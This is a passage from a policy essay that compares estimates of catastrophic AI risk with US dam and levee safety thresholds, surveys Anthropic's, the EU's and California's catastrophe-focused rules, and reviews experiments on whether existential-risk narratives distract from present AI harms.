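The bureau justifies the first figure by comparing it with the average American's chance of dying from any cause in a given year, which is about 90 times higher. The line stops falling at one in a million because reducing the risk further would cost too much for the benefit.

A 10 per cent chance over five years is about 2.1 per cent a year. For an event that kills a million people, this is about 21,000 times the bureau's line. The comparison is harsh because the line applies to one dam, while the Delphi figures cover all the world's AI systems. If all 360 structures could kill a million people each and were exactly on the line, the chance of at least one failure in five years would be about 0.18 per cent, assuming independent failures. The Delphi figure is still more than 50 times as high. So if "catastrophe" means a million deaths,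 Saeri and colleagues are right by a wide margin, even if the experts' estimates are several times too high.

But an AI risk can also reach the top level of the Delphi scale by causing $100 billion in losses, and the bureau's chart counts only deaths. The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) has similar rules for levees. Its *Incorporating Life Safety in to Planning Studies* (2019) sets numerical limits for deaths, then considers economic and environmental damage without a limit for either. USACE (2022) also gives priority to life safety. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), a manual on dams and levees, asks engineers to consider economic losses "as appropriate". It also lists grief, stress and the loss of a loved landscape, and notes that their effects can include suicides and spending on mental health, but it sets no limit for these harms.

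Converting $100 billion into about 7,100 deaths, as before, would extend the line to money and put the limit at one in a million a year. But the dam guidelines do not include this conversion, and the panel's averages do not show how much of each 10 per cent came from deaths. For a risk such as AI-assisted weapons, even a small part would be enough to exceed the limit. If only a hundredth of the 10 per cent were a chance of a million deaths, that would be about one in 5,000 a year, or 200 times the line for a single dam. For environmental harm or unemployment, the experts may have been thinking mostly of money, in which case the dam guidelines set no limit.

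The guidelines also leave room for judgment, despite the word "mandatory". The 2019 manual says they were "never intended to be operated as strict criteria". At the Bureau of Reclamation, engineers can't justify action just by showing that a risk is above the line. They have to write a case that also covers the dam's design, its condition and their confidence in the estimate. If their confidence is low, they normally try to understand the risk better first. The bureau also considers more than the size of the risk when it sets priorities, and it says it takes no position on how much risk society should accept.

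Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested the figure of one in 10,000 for members of the public exposed to a risk "in the wider interest of society", and one in 1,000 for workers. Both figures were judgments about how much risk to accept in return for a benefit, and nobody has yet settled that trade-off for AI. Touzet and colleagues propose that regulators set tolerance thresholds for AI in advance and compare them with each developer's modelled risks. They leave the level to democratic debate.

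### Separate rules for catastrophes

Some developers and regulators avoid ranking all harms together by giving catastrophic risks their own rules. The AI company Anthropic describes two such sets of rules in its *Transparency Hub*, last updated in July 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, requires stronger security and safeguards for any AI model whose capabilities reach a set threshold. The thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research in key fields, including AI development. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, from December 2025, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

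Anthropic manages other harms more loosely. In 2025 it published a framework that sorts them into physical, psychological, economic and societal harms and harms to individual autonomy. It also studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity, and enforces a usage policy. But its *Transparency Hub* lists no threshold for any of these harms at which Anthropic must add safeguards.

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Saeri and colleagues cite a Time article on the change, headlined "Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge", when they warn that self-regulation may fail. A voluntary threshold therefore offers less protection against a harm than it seems to, because the company can change what happens when a model crosses it.

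The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including those to public health and fundamental rights. Touzet and colleagues note that the code calls for companies to model these risks. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding and lets the European Commission fine developers of such models from August 2026. The Act deals with discrimination mostly through separate duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

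California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Anthropic's compliance framework also addresses, does include an exchange rate between casualties and property damage. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. These thresholds equate each death or serious injury with $20 million of damage, 200 times the rate implied by the Delphi scale's threshold for catastrophe. Because the definition requires a single incident, it excludes harms that build up slowly, such as unemployment or loneliness, however large the total.

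Capability thresholds need no exchange rate between harms, because testers only have to find out whether a model can, for example, help someone make a pathogen. But as Touzet and colleagues point out, capabilities are a source of risk, not a measure of it. A test result does not show how many people are likely to die, so a company can't use it to judge whether the next million dollars would do more good elsewhere.

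### Why catastrophes come first, and what that leaves out

These arrangements imply that catastrophic risk takes priority, since only a catastrophic capability automatically triggers new safeguards. One reason is that some catastrophes are irreversible. A government can compensate people who lose their jobs, and a company can change a chatbot that makes its users anxious, but extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake. Large disasters also alarm people more than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents, which is why the Army Corps' line for deaths becomes stricter as the toll rises.

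Another reason is that different institutions can reduce different harms. Saeri and colleagues argue that inequality and the concentration of power arise from how markets work, so they call for competition policy and labour protection rather than work by developers' safety teams. A list that ranked securing a model against running a national retraining scheme would be of little use to a safety team, which can do the first but not the second, or to a labour ministry. A finance ministry that funds both kinds of work would still need to compare them.

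Taken literally, the rule puts any reduction in catastrophic risk ahead of everything else, which would be absurd. A developer would have to halve a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster before doing anything about suicides among its users. A threshold avoids this, because the developer can spend money on reducing other harms once the risk falls below it. But if nobody can tell whether the risk is below the threshold, work on the other harms could be delayed indefinitely.

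*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) objects to defining AI safety as the prevention of catastrophes from future systems. Under that definition, research on present harms would automatically have low priority unless someone showed that it also reduced a future catastrophe. Governments seeking advice on AI safety would leave out people who understand present harms. Companies could also talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

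*Brainrot* (2026), which argues that researchers overlook addiction to AI and the loss of skills, gives a different explanation for the neglect. According to the paper, companies work on reducing harms that the law already covers, such as discrimination and hate speech, and harms that affect their profits. They also prefer to work on harms that are easy to identify, and damage to thinking and mental health is hard to identify. On this account, some present harms get plenty of attention, and the focus on catastrophic risk is not the main reason that others get little. The paper leaves it to future work to test how much each factor matters.

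Regulators could try to write a threshold for psychological harm, but limits modelled on the dam guidelines would be either far too lax or impossible to meet. Suppose that a death counts as 40 lost years of life and a month of moderate depression as 0.033, as in the earlier calculation with disability weights. A one-in-10,000 annual chance of death is then an average loss of 0.004 years per person, the same as a 12 per cent chance of a month's depression. A limit based on that individual risk would allow 120 million cases a year among a billion users. The bureau's sloping line instead limits a dam's total expected deaths to one every 1,000 years, or 0.04 years of life lost per year. A limit based on that total would allow about one case a year.

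A threshold could instead depend on evidence about a product. For example, a company might have to change a chatbot if a randomised trial found that it raised the rate of depression among users by more than one percentage point. Someone would still have to choose the figure, as with the threshold for dams.

### Does fear of catastrophe displace other concerns?

Critics often say that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from harms already happening. *Big bang, low bar*, which defends taking existential risk seriously, responds to a 2023 Nature editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

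*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the idea with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 from the United States and 1,500 from Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, or to a control group that read none. Everyone then rated several possible effects of AI.

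The table shows how reading about existential risks changed the average rating compared with the control group.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

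The researchers preregistered 69 hypotheses and corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, only the two results for existential harm and the +0.18 for immediate harm are statistically significant. The −0.42, the only result that fits the distraction hypothesis, narrowly missed significance, and the effect did not reappear in the larger third study. In that study, people in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

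The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence about budgets, because someone rating harms from 1 to 10 can raise one score without lowering another, while a ministry with a fixed budget must take money from one harm to spend more on another. The experiments also measured opinions right after people read the headlines, whereas critics worry about the effects of years of news coverage and lobbying. The researchers could test the effect on budgets more directly by asking people, ideally officials who allocate research grants, to divide a fixed sum between the harms after reading the headlines.

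*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It accepts the result as evidence that individuals are not distracted from current harms, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. By contrast, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes the finding, but criticises Hoes for describing existential risk as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. An earlier forum post, *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, had reached much the same conclusion.

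### What has moved money and law

Concern about catastrophe has influenced policy. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives three examples: the international summit that British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023; more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk; and SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed. The paper links all three to concern about one kind of harm rather than to a comparison of many. An argument about catastrophe can therefore attract money without a ranking, but that money might not otherwise have gone to present harms. A donor worried about extinction might have given it to work on pandemics or nuclear weapons instead.

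A ranking can affect budgets, as when the Environmental Protection Agency told its regional offices to request money for high-risk areas. Showing the same for AI would require a budget or bill that changed after a ranking came out and a document that gives the ranking as a reason. The Delphi study appeared in June 2026, after the EU's code, Anthropic's compliance framework and the February revision of its scaling policy, so its published results can't have shaped any of them. Two of the panel's five most severe risks, competitive dynamics and power centralisation, are missing from both Anthropic's thresholds and the EU's four named risks. If a later version of either list added one of these risks and cited the panel, that would be good evidence that the ranking influenced the change.
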